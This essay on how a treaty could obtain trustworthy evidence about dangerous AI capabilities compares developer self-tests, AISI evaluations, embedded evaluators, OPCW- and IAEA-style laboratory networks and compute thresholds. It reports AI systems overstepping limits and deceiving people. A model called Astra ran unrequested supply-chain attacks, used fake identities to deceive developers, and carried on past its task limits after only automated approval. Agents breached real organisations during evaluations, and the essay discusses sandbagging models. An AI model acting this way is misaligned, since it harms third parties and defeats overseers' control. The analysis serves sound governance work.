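The evidence was strong but left much to judgement. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a general objective, and were not allowed to offer it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a build without some of the browser's usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. However, two targets are not obviously "many", and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests of the model. OpenAI sensibly withheld the products' names while their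 makers repaired the flaws, but this means outsiders can't check how well protected the targets were.

For biology, OpenAI had to invent numerical cut-offs. In one test, Astra predicted how small changes to a human protein affect its function, scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI provisionally set the Critical cut-off at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and conceded that choosing it was difficult. Astra scored 0.40 and also fell short on the other three tests, so OpenAI kept it at the High level for biology. Astra would have exceeded a cut-off of 0.35 on the protein test. OpenAI may well have chosen reasonable numbers, but a treaty would need proof that the tester had fixed the cut-off before seeing the score.

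Anthropic likewise judged Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, against its own chemical and biological thresholds. Each company defines its own thresholds, so one company's finding that a model is below the threshold can't be compared directly with another's.

The companies also decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and began releasing it two days later, because the company judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough. Under a treaty, the parties would make that decision, so a developer would have more to lose from an honest declaration.

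### What AISI found with the classifiers off

AISI's test of Astra shows what an outside evaluator can learn when a developer gives it unusual access. AISI gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise.

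Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

OpenAI's own test had made Astra look much better. It used hacking tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results can be correct, because they come from different scenarios. But a delegate who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought Astra much more likely to stay within its instructions than AISI found it to be. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra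 Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the adverse outside findings, although the system card included them.

The system card also reports attack activity in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. To reconcile 12% with 29.2%, a delegate would need the run logs and the rule for counting an attack.

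If OpenAI's cyber classifiers had been on, the test might have shown only that the classifiers worked. Access to Astra's reasoning also showed that, in a subset of runs where it was likely to exceed the limits of its task, it always considered those limits and often exceeded them anyway. It frequently asked for permission, and sometimes carried on after only an automated reply, even when it recognised in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

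For a treaty, this is better evidence about the model's conduct than about its ability. According to the system card, other AI models simulated every outside system Astra used. A completed attack therefore shows that Astra attempted all the steps, but not that the malicious code would have worked. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. Astra's later takeover of Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is much stronger evidence for listing autonomous network intrusion.

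### When a government controls access

AISI got to test Astra before release, but Anthropic launched another American model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute. Anthropic had let comparable American bodies test the model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

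Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. These accounts describe a request rather than a legal ban. A senior US official defended the move to Politico by saying "they're American companies".

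On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in the Indian Express, reports that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". By December, AISI had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, Help Net Security reported.

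If a close ally can lose access for several weeks, a rival state could hardly count on getting any. A home government could also let evaluators test only the models it expected to do well, or admit only evaluators it trusted. The published results would then be misleading as a whole, even if each one was accurate.

### Rivals and embedded evaluators

One way to get a more critical test is to have a competitor run it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses and unexpected behaviour. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that each company would have had access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary online service and would have kept none of the data. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the plan excluded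 unreleased models. The companies neared a deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it lapsed after reaching the contracts stage.

A competitor has good reason to look hard for faults, which would help correct the bias towards low scores. But it might exaggerate what it found, or go easy on the other company to avoid a harsh report in return. Without access to unreleased models, neither company could have provided evidence for a designation before launch.

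Both companies have since turned to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's first was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly and with which it already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

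Anthropic's October agreement with METR is stricter. Six METR staff get almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, except to user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its analysis, but can ask it to redact information in a few predefined categories.

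In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can get unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and interviews with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their first projects concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misconduct. None tests hacking or biology skills, so they won't directly produce the kind of evidence a listing needs. But an embedded evaluator could find out whether the company got a higher score internally than the one it published, which no outside test can show.

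OpenAI linked these agreements to the White House accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The commitments are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding". A company that disliked an evaluator's findings could choose a different evaluator for its next model.

### What the law can compel

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies with the law, if the developer's documents do not settle this, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's online interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide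 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power would be useful to a treaty, but it has two limits. It covers models put on the EU market, so it generally can't produce evidence about models that developers use only internally or sell only elsewhere. The Act also protects trade secrets and source code. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects it, so the parties to a treaty would need such an agreement to see the full results.

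American state laws rely more on what companies disclose. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report on their assessments when they release a new model. Developers must also describe how far they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any. New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly similar duties from 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

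An audit under a law of this kind would mainly show whether a company had followed its own plan. It could expose a developer that skipped a promised test or misreported a score, but a treaty body could not learn from it whether the test was any good or whether the threshold was too high.

Courts can obtain internal records, though usually only after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The federal government may eventually require developers to disclose more. The task force that Trump set up on 4 October has until 1 February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI. It is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. These reports would cover harm that had already happened, but a state proposing a listing would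 often want evidence before the harm occurs.

### The case for using developers' data

Excluding developers' own results from treaty decisions would discard some of the best evidence. Few outsiders could have run OpenAI's browser test, which let Astra use up to 64 helper agents. Developers also know which settings bring out a model's abilities, and they can read its full reasoning. In transcripts of an older biology test, OpenAI found that some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable in the test software. An evaluator who saw only the final scores would have missed this.

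Developers also have security reasons for restricting access. A model version without safeguards is dangerous if it leaks, and outside evaluators can lose control of a test. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking evaluations.

Chemical regulators have long relied on data from companies with a stake in the result. A manufacturer that wants to sell a pesticide normally pays for the safety studies, and inspectors check that the laboratories follow Good Laboratory Practice. The cost therefore falls on the company that will profit rather than on the public. The regulator receives detailed reports that other scientists can sometimes obtain and re-examine.

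The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows why those reports matter. A study funded by its manufacturer had concluded that it did not selectively harm the developing brain. In 2018 the scientists Axel Mie, Christina Rudén and Philippe Grandjean reanalysed the data and found changes in a brain measurement at every dose, which the study's summary had not reported. They also found that the study had detected no effect on behaviour from lead, a known neurotoxin included as a check, so its failure to find selective harm from chlorpyrifos was not reassuring.

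Evaluators could run a similar check on AI tests. Before accepting a developer's low score, they could test an older model that they know has the ability, using the same harness and budget. If that model also failed, they would have good reason to reject the low score. The check would not catch a developer that had trained its new model to underperform.

### When a developer wants a high score

OpenAI's declaration that Astra was Critical is the best recent evidence that a developer will report an unwelcome result. The declaration delayed parts of the model's development and release and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also spoke publicly about the matter in August, before it was sure that Astra was Critical.

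But the declaration benefited OpenAI. It advertised a very capable model to customers who defend networks. It also came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, when silence about a stronger model could have harmed the company if the facts had emerged later. And because OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, it could expect a delay of only weeks. The declaration is therefore fair evidence that OpenAI will disclose a danger when it controls the consequences, but weaker evidence that it would do so if a treaty might keep the model off the market.

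A developer's incentive to understate danger can reverse when a treaty lists a whole capability class, because the controls would also apply to competitors. Suppose a listing would cost a leading developer $100 million in monitoring and customer checks, but would slow its rivals enough to earn it another $300 million. The developer would gain $200 million overall, giving it a reason to exaggerate the danger. If the treaty instead listed only that developer's model, the developer would bear the cost without the gain, and would have a reason to understate the same capability.

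Access controls would be particularly hard on companies that publish their models' weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters and check who its customers are, as OpenAI already does for advanced security work, but nobody can add those controls to a downloaded copy. A listing that required them might change little for OpenAI but prevent some competitors from releasing their models openly. Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, so a Chinese delegate might reasonably question an American company's motives for supplying evidence.

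Developers who publish a model's weights also give up most of the control described above. AISI and CAISI could jointly test the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, without depending on its developer for continued access. A treaty that relied on voluntary access would probably yield fuller evidence about open models than about closed ones, even though AISI's 2026 comparison put two leading open models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

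The parties should therefore ask how much each possible result would have hurt the developer when it reported the score. A high score reported before anyone proposed a listing deserves more trust than one that appears during the negotiations. High scores are also easier to check than low ones. If a developer claims that its model broke into a browser, another state's experts can run the same attack on the same version of the browser, as long as they receive the details in confidence. They would need access to the model itself to check a claim that it failed.

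## Would independent or intergovernmental testing be needed?

A state that doubts a developer's claim that its model failed a test must either have its own experts test the model or rely on a tester it trusts. States could organise that testing in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who holds the model | Who sees the data | Who would probably trust the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited developer tests | The developer | The developer | The developer and its auditors | Customers and the home government |
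| Accredited private evaluators | A company or nonprofit that meets a published standard | Usually the developer | The evaluator and, during inspections, the accrediting body | The home government and its allies, if the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator |
| National institutes that accept one another's results | A government institute | The developer, or the institute if the weights are downloadable | The participating governments | Those governments, and a rival only if its own institute takes part |
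| An international body | Its own laboratory, or national laboratories it has designated | The developer or the body, in a sealed facility | The body and, in confidence, the parties | Most parties, including rivals whose laboratories qualify |

Audits are the easiest to arrange because the model stays with the company. An auditor who reads the logs can discover that a company ran forty attempts and reported only the ten least successful. But the auditor can check only the tests the company chose to run.

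A private evaluator can set harder tests. Accreditation, in which an outside body checks the evaluator's staff and procedures against a standard, would give foreign governments some assurance about its work. But the evaluator would still be subject to pressure from its own government. The White House can ask companies to withhold models from AISI, and it can also ask an American evaluator not to share its findings abroad.

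National institutes could copy the OECD's arrangement for chemical safety studies, in which governments accept one another's data but draw their own conclusions. This would work best among allies. The US government set up CAISI to assess both American and "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, and a Chinese delegate could reasonably ask whether it tests both equally rigorously. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has offered Britain as one of the "honest brokers" between nations, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's AISI has the money and skill for that role, but it needs Washington's continued permission to test the leading American models.

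No international body tests AI models in this way, so the best precedents for one are the organisations that check chemical and nuclear materials.

### How the OPCW tests its testers

The OPCW has its own laboratory but relies on a network of national ones to analyse samples from inspections and suspected attacks. Any laboratory in a member state can try to join, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. It first needs accreditation, usually to ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories.

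The laboratory then takes the OPCW's proficiency tests. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California get six samples and have 15 days to identify any suspected chemical weapons compounds in them. One laboratory prepares the samples and another marks the answers. In the fiftieth test, the OPCW's laboratory prepared the samples and a French defence laboratory marked the answers (OPCW, 2022). Twenty-two laboratories from 18 countries took part.

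To qualify, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. It normally has to take at least one test a year to keep its place, and it stops receiving real samples if it does badly.

OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) shows that 29 laboratories in 24 countries held this status in March 2026, four of them under temporary suspension. The published grades suggest that these four were the Japanese, Polish and Romanian laboratories and one of India's two. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all had laboratories in good standing, and both Russian ones had earned an A in each of their last three tests. A government can't easily dismiss the network's methods when its own laboratories have passed the same tests.

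When OPCW inspectors take a sample for analysis elsewhere, they seal it and record everyone who handles it. The inspected state may keep a portion. The OPCW's laboratory divides the rest, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse it. Each portion typically travels with a blank, which contains no relevant chemical, and a control, to which OPCW staff have added a known one. The labels don't reveal which is which. If a laboratory reports a relevant chemical in the blank or misses the one in the control, its work is faulty.

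The control samples led to a public dispute after the Salisbury attack. In April 2018 Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different chemical agent, in the samples. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put a precursor of BZ in the control sample. Russia also proposed a joint investigation with Britain, but the OPCW's Executive Council rejected the proposal by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. The split samples therefore did not convince Russia, the government under suspicion, but 19 months later Russia let the conference list the agents.

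The OPCW's method suits some questions about AI better than others. OPCW laboratories mainly report which chemicals are present. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* describes the analysis as "primarily qualitative" and explains that the usual international criteria can't be applied unchanged because they are based on quantitative results. Whether any AI system can take over a server is a similar yes-or-no question, but two good laboratories may disagree by chance about whether a model succeeds more than half the time.

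The treaty would then need a rule for combining the laboratories' results, and the parties would have to choose it before anyone saw a score. In the earlier invented example, laboratories' results scattered around 42%, and about 31% of laboratories would have put the model over a 50% threshold. If designation requires two laboratories to both put the model over the threshold, and their results are independent, the chance of designation is 0.31², or about 10%. If one of the two is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.69², or about 52%.

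### How the IAEA combines a laboratory with a network

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, does more of its own laboratory work. A country first declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors then measure items on site and take small samples of uranium or plutonium. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because work with enriched uranium leaves particles that are very hard to remove.

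The samples go to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, under codes that hide where they came from. Staff there analyse most of the nuclear material themselves. They screen the cloths and send many on to a network of national laboratories. More than one laboratory often examines cloths from the same place. The agency also sends out samples of known composition to check the laboratories' accuracy. Its own analysts then compare all the results with the state's declaration, and its Board of Governors decides how to respond to any discrepancy.

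In 2003 the cloths picked up particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. Two years later the agency examined parts from Pakistan, and the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the particles. The laboratories had correctly identified the particles in 2003, but the agency needed a third country's help to investigate where they had come from. Similarly, an AI laboratory could prove that a model had broken into a simulated network, and the parties could still disagree about what that meant.

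A permanent laboratory would still be useful for AI. It could preserve old models and their harnesses, store the secret half of the question bank, and supply models of known ability for checking other testers' work. A network would add staff and let sceptical governments take part in the testing.

The IAEA is a weaker precedent for gaining access to the countries that matter most. The five states recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, open only the facilities they choose to IAEA inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent, since OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries.

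### What could replace a split sample?

Model weights are easier to share among laboratories than a chemical sample, because every copy is exact and testing doesn't use any of it up. But sharing weights carries a commercial risk that sharing a few drops of a nerve agent does not, because a laboratory that receives them has the developer's whole product and could sell it.

The parties could have two designated laboratories test a model independently without anyone removing a copy of its weights. The developer would load the model onto computers in a sealed facility, and inspectors would record a digital fingerprint of the weights and of the software that runs them. Each laboratory would then test a separate running copy there, using its own harness and its own unpublished tasks.

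The facility could also limit how much data leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. A run of 10 million tokens produces about 40 megabytes of text, so 300 such runs would produce about 12 gigabytes, or roughly 1% of the size of the weights. A limit slightly above 12 gigabytes would allow the tests and make it hard to smuggle the weights out.

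A matching fingerprint would prove that both laboratories had tested the same file, but the developer might have supplied the wrong file. If the model is already on sale, inspectors could send the same prompts to the sealed copy and the public service and compare the answers. For an unreleased model, they would have to compare the sealed copy with the version the company's staff use, and embedded evaluators could help with this.

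Controls would work much as they do in chemistry. The facility could give the laboratories several models under code letters, including an older one known to have the ability and a weak one known to lack it. If a laboratory couldn't get the older model to succeed, its low score for the new model would be weak evidence that the new model lacked the ability. The blinding would be imperfect, because experienced testers can often recognise a model from the way it writes.

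Coded models could also serve as a qualifying test for laboratories. A laboratory might receive six models, including some that another laboratory had trained to hide an ability, and have 15 working days to report what each could do. Many evaluators would probably struggle at first, as those in the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues did.

### Theft, dangerous tests and scarce staff

The best argument against giving each testing laboratory a copy of a model's weights is the risk of theft. If 29 laboratories, as many as the OPCW has designated, each held the weights and each had an independent 1% chance per year of having them stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 25%. A single facility with the same defences would face a 1% chance, although it would probably attract more determined thieves and would need much better security.

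The tests are also worth stealing, because a good biology test reveals which steps beginners fail at, and a hacking test may include flaws that nobody has fixed. If laboratories in two dozen countries held the tests, some of their governments could learn more from the questions than from the model. The body could keep the most hazardous tasks at the facility and use safe substitutes elsewhere, as Hong and colleagues did.

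Computing costs look manageable, at least for tests of hacking ability. At the price per run on AISI's harder simulation, two laboratories could make 300 runs each for about $101,000. A sealed facility would cost far more because it would need its own chips, many of which might sit idle between tests.

A testing body might also have trouble getting advanced AI chips. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in other countries. A testing centre in Singapore, which would otherwise be a sensible neutral site, might therefore need US permission to open, and perhaps further permission to let Chinese scientists use its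 computers.

A shortage of skilled staff is probably the tightest constraint. Few people are good at drawing out a model's abilities, and developers can pay them more than a government can. The OPCW has spent years addressing a similar shortage. It offers newcomers an easier test to prepare for the real ones, and it pairs laboratories so that staff can train at an established one. An AI body could do the same, but for its first few years it would have to rely on a handful of institutes, mostly in rich countries.

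### When the test does the damage

An evaluation can harm outsiders even when experienced testers run it. AISI disclosed an incident, involving 122 runs in July 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

An international laboratory would run models without safeguards on tasks chosen because they are dangerous. If one of those models broke into a ministry's network in another country, that country's government might not believe it was an accident, especially if scientists from a rival state had been running the model. Governments already have reason to worry about AI systems in their networks, since Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed in September that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government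 website, Business Standard reported.

The scientists' open letter of October 2026 was mainly about containment. Its signatories came from 34 countries and included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want frontier models to be air-gapped at first, which means cut off from outside networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. A testing body would need strict containment whether or not he is right.

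An air gap would protect the weights as well as the public, but it would make testing slower and less realistic. Outside scientists would have to travel to the facility instead of connecting remotely. Evaluators would also have to build a substitute for every website or outside service that a task needed, and a model might easily detect the imitation. The parties could accept these drawbacks for the most dangerous tests and use looser controls for the rest. They should also agree on whom to call if an agent escapes, and the new US–Chinese incident channel would be an obvious choice for those two countries.

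### Who wants an international tester?

The body that the scientists propose would set containment standards, which would make testing safer. It would also keep a registry of serious incidents, which they think should eventually be public and which would give a treaty some evidence of actual harm. But the body would not necessarily test models, and states would still need someone to measure what a model can do. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks the bloc's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

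OpenAI wants the United States to lead work on global technical standards, including measures of how far AI systems are automating AI research, common ways to classify incidents, and shared benchmarks for safeguards, as Rai reported in September. Differences between evaluation methods make findings hard to compare across borders, which is OpenAI's reason for wanting shared standards and a good reason for a treaty to use them. But OpenAI doesn't want the standards to turn automatically into licences or mandatory approval before release, and each government would decide how to use them. Such standards could supply the written method for a treaty test, but they would not oblige a company to take it.

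The US administration prefers voluntary commitments, and Trump opposes worldwide regulation, though he told Fox News in November that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules for AI. His resistance to binding safety requirements appears to be shifting, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. His task force has said that developers must report security incidents, but this domestic requirement is a much smaller step than admitting foreign testers.

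China's public statements favour international rules but give few details about testing. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that no single country or company can find effective solutions alone. He supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called on Beijing and Washington to discuss globally applicable rules and standards.

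China has also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in July, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported. The RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists the new organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, which do not include testing for dangerous capabilities. The organisation could take that on later, but the US government would be unlikely to trust a laboratory in Shanghai, just as the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust CAISI.

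The US and Chinese governments share some concerns. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that their dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither country gains when criminals acquire these capabilities, so joint testing may be easiest to begin with them. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

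Judging by its practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States might one day let foreign scientists test a model inside an American facility, but it would be very unlikely to let the weights leave the country. It has admitted OPCW inspectors for decades, but when the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it insisted that no sample collected in the United States could go to a foreign laboratory. A law passed the next year also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

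China would give up less than the United States by allowing foreign testing, because foreign institutes can already test its many downloadable models. Most of the closed models they would want to test are American, so the United States would expect something else in return, perhaps access to Chinese models before release.

### The UN's scientists don't test models

The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and assess existing research on AI's capabilities and risks. They don't run models and can't require developers to provide them.

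The panel's work resembles that of the Stockholm Convention's review committee. It could tell delegates whether a published evaluation measured what its authors claimed, whether other studies agreed, and where the evidence was thin. This would help because few foreign ministries employ anyone who can judge a test harness. But the panel depends on what others publish. If a developer released only its most reassuring results, the panel could point out that the sample was poor, but it wouldn't know what the other results were.

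Giving the panel its own laboratory would be a mistake because the scientists who ran an AI test would also judge whether it was good enough. The WTO's Appellate Body criticised this kind of overlap in the hormone-treated beef case. The United States also voted against appointing the panel's members, so it might resist a testing body more strongly if the panel ran it.

### Matching the tester to the decision

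A capability-class listing rarely needs an international laboratory. The parties have to know that some AI system has the ability, and independent replication can show that. If a downloadable model has the ability, any state can run the test on its own computers. If only a closed model has it, states may not have to wait long for a downloadable model that does, because downloadable models tend to catch up in hacking within months, and even a quick listing takes about that long. If waiting looks too dangerous, provisional control could apply in the meantime.

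Tests of whether AI helps people make biological weapons are harder to replicate, because a second trial with beginners would take months and might again be too small to give a clear result. Scientists from rival states would do better to design one large trial together, agree beforehand on what would count as uplift, and observe the trial.

Before designating a named model, the parties should want tests from at least two designated laboratories, including one outside the developer's country and its close allies. Both would test a sealed copy of the model, and the developer would see the methods and could object to the test harness. If the model clearly succeeded, the logs would probably persuade most delegates. Results close to the threshold would go to a third laboratory under a rule the parties had already agreed.

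Before accepting an exemption for a leading model, the developer's rivals would have to believe that nobody had swapped the model, held back effort or trained it to fail. A report from somebody else's laboratory is unlikely to convince them of all that, so they would want their own experts present during the testing.

Nuclear arms control came close to such a test. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed ways to confirm that a container held plutonium with the characteristics of weapons material, without revealing a weapon's design. An instrument measured the contents behind an "information barrier" and showed inspectors only whether the plutonium met agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass. The host country worried that the instrument would leak secrets, and the inspectors worried that the host had rigged it. Engineers demonstrated prototypes, but the governments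 never put the system into use.

A jointly supervised AI test could borrow part of this. Experts from both sides would examine the harness and the simulated network beforehand. The visitors would bring sealed tasks that the developer had never seen, and they could order further training inside the facility to bring out any hidden abilities. The developer's engineers would also try, under observation, to get the highest score they could. The visitors would have to read the logs as well as see a pass or fail result, because the credibility of a claim that the model can't do something depends on how hard everyone tried to make it do so. The developer would have to accept that the visitors might learn something about how its model works.

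A treaty could let the developer choose whether to admit a joint testing team. If a leading model had passed the designation test, or its developer had refused to let anyone run one, the listing's controls would apply until the developer admitted the team. This would give the company and its government a reason to agree, and other states would not have to trust that the model was safe in the meantime.

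## Could a listing rest on other evidence?

If a developer refuses to admit testers, or testing would take too long, the parties would have to decide on other grounds. They could measure the computing power that went into a model, look at what has already gone wrong, or ask experts. The table rates these three kinds of evidence against the five tests a sceptical state might apply. The ratings are judgements, which the rest of the section explains.

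| Test | Training compute | Incidents | Structured expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Weak: the count points to no particular danger | Strong for what happened, weaker for what might happen next | Strong if organisers ask the treaty's exact question |
| Validated method | Strong as a count, weak as a measure of danger | Mixed: investigators can establish events more easily than causes | Weak unless organisers check the experts' accuracy |
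| Reproducibility | Strong if inspectors can see the records | Weak: nobody can rerun the event, only re-examine the logs | Moderate: a second panel may answer differently |
| Open data and provenance | Weak while companies can keep the figures private | Depends on who kept the logs | Strong if organisers publish every answer and its reasons |
| Independence | Possible, since inspectors can count chips and hours | Partial: the victim has its own records | Difficult, since many experts work with developers |

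### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model, usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For most language models a good estimate is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion weights per token and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, so *C* is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

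Inspectors can check such a figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they need at least a week for 10²² operations and at least two years for 10²⁴. Evaluators have no such check for a score on a hacking test. The count also doesn't depend on whether the model refuses requests or detects that it is in a test. A government can also apply a limit on operations before anyone trains the model.

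Some laws already use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found suggested compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This 10,000-fold range suggests that nobody has derived the threshold from a measured danger. Under their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a network of government AI safety institutes would set the threshold. Developers of models above it would have to undergo audits of their security and management, and the institutes or other public bodies would evaluate the models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found a model's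 risk unacceptable, participating states would have to pause its development.

Compute therefore determines which models the institutes examine, and evaluations largely determine what happens to them. The threshold also shifts the burden of proof. In the dispute over brominated dioxins, China's member wanted those who favoured action to prove their case. Under the conditional treaty, a developer above the threshold would instead have to convince the institutes that its model was acceptably safe. That would be hard to show with evaluations, which are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Scholefield and colleagues quote AISI's warning that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. They would let the institutes ask for a safety case, a structured argument that can draw on other evidence, but the institutes would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

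### A treaty that bans by the number

A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with three thresholds.

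| Activity | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |

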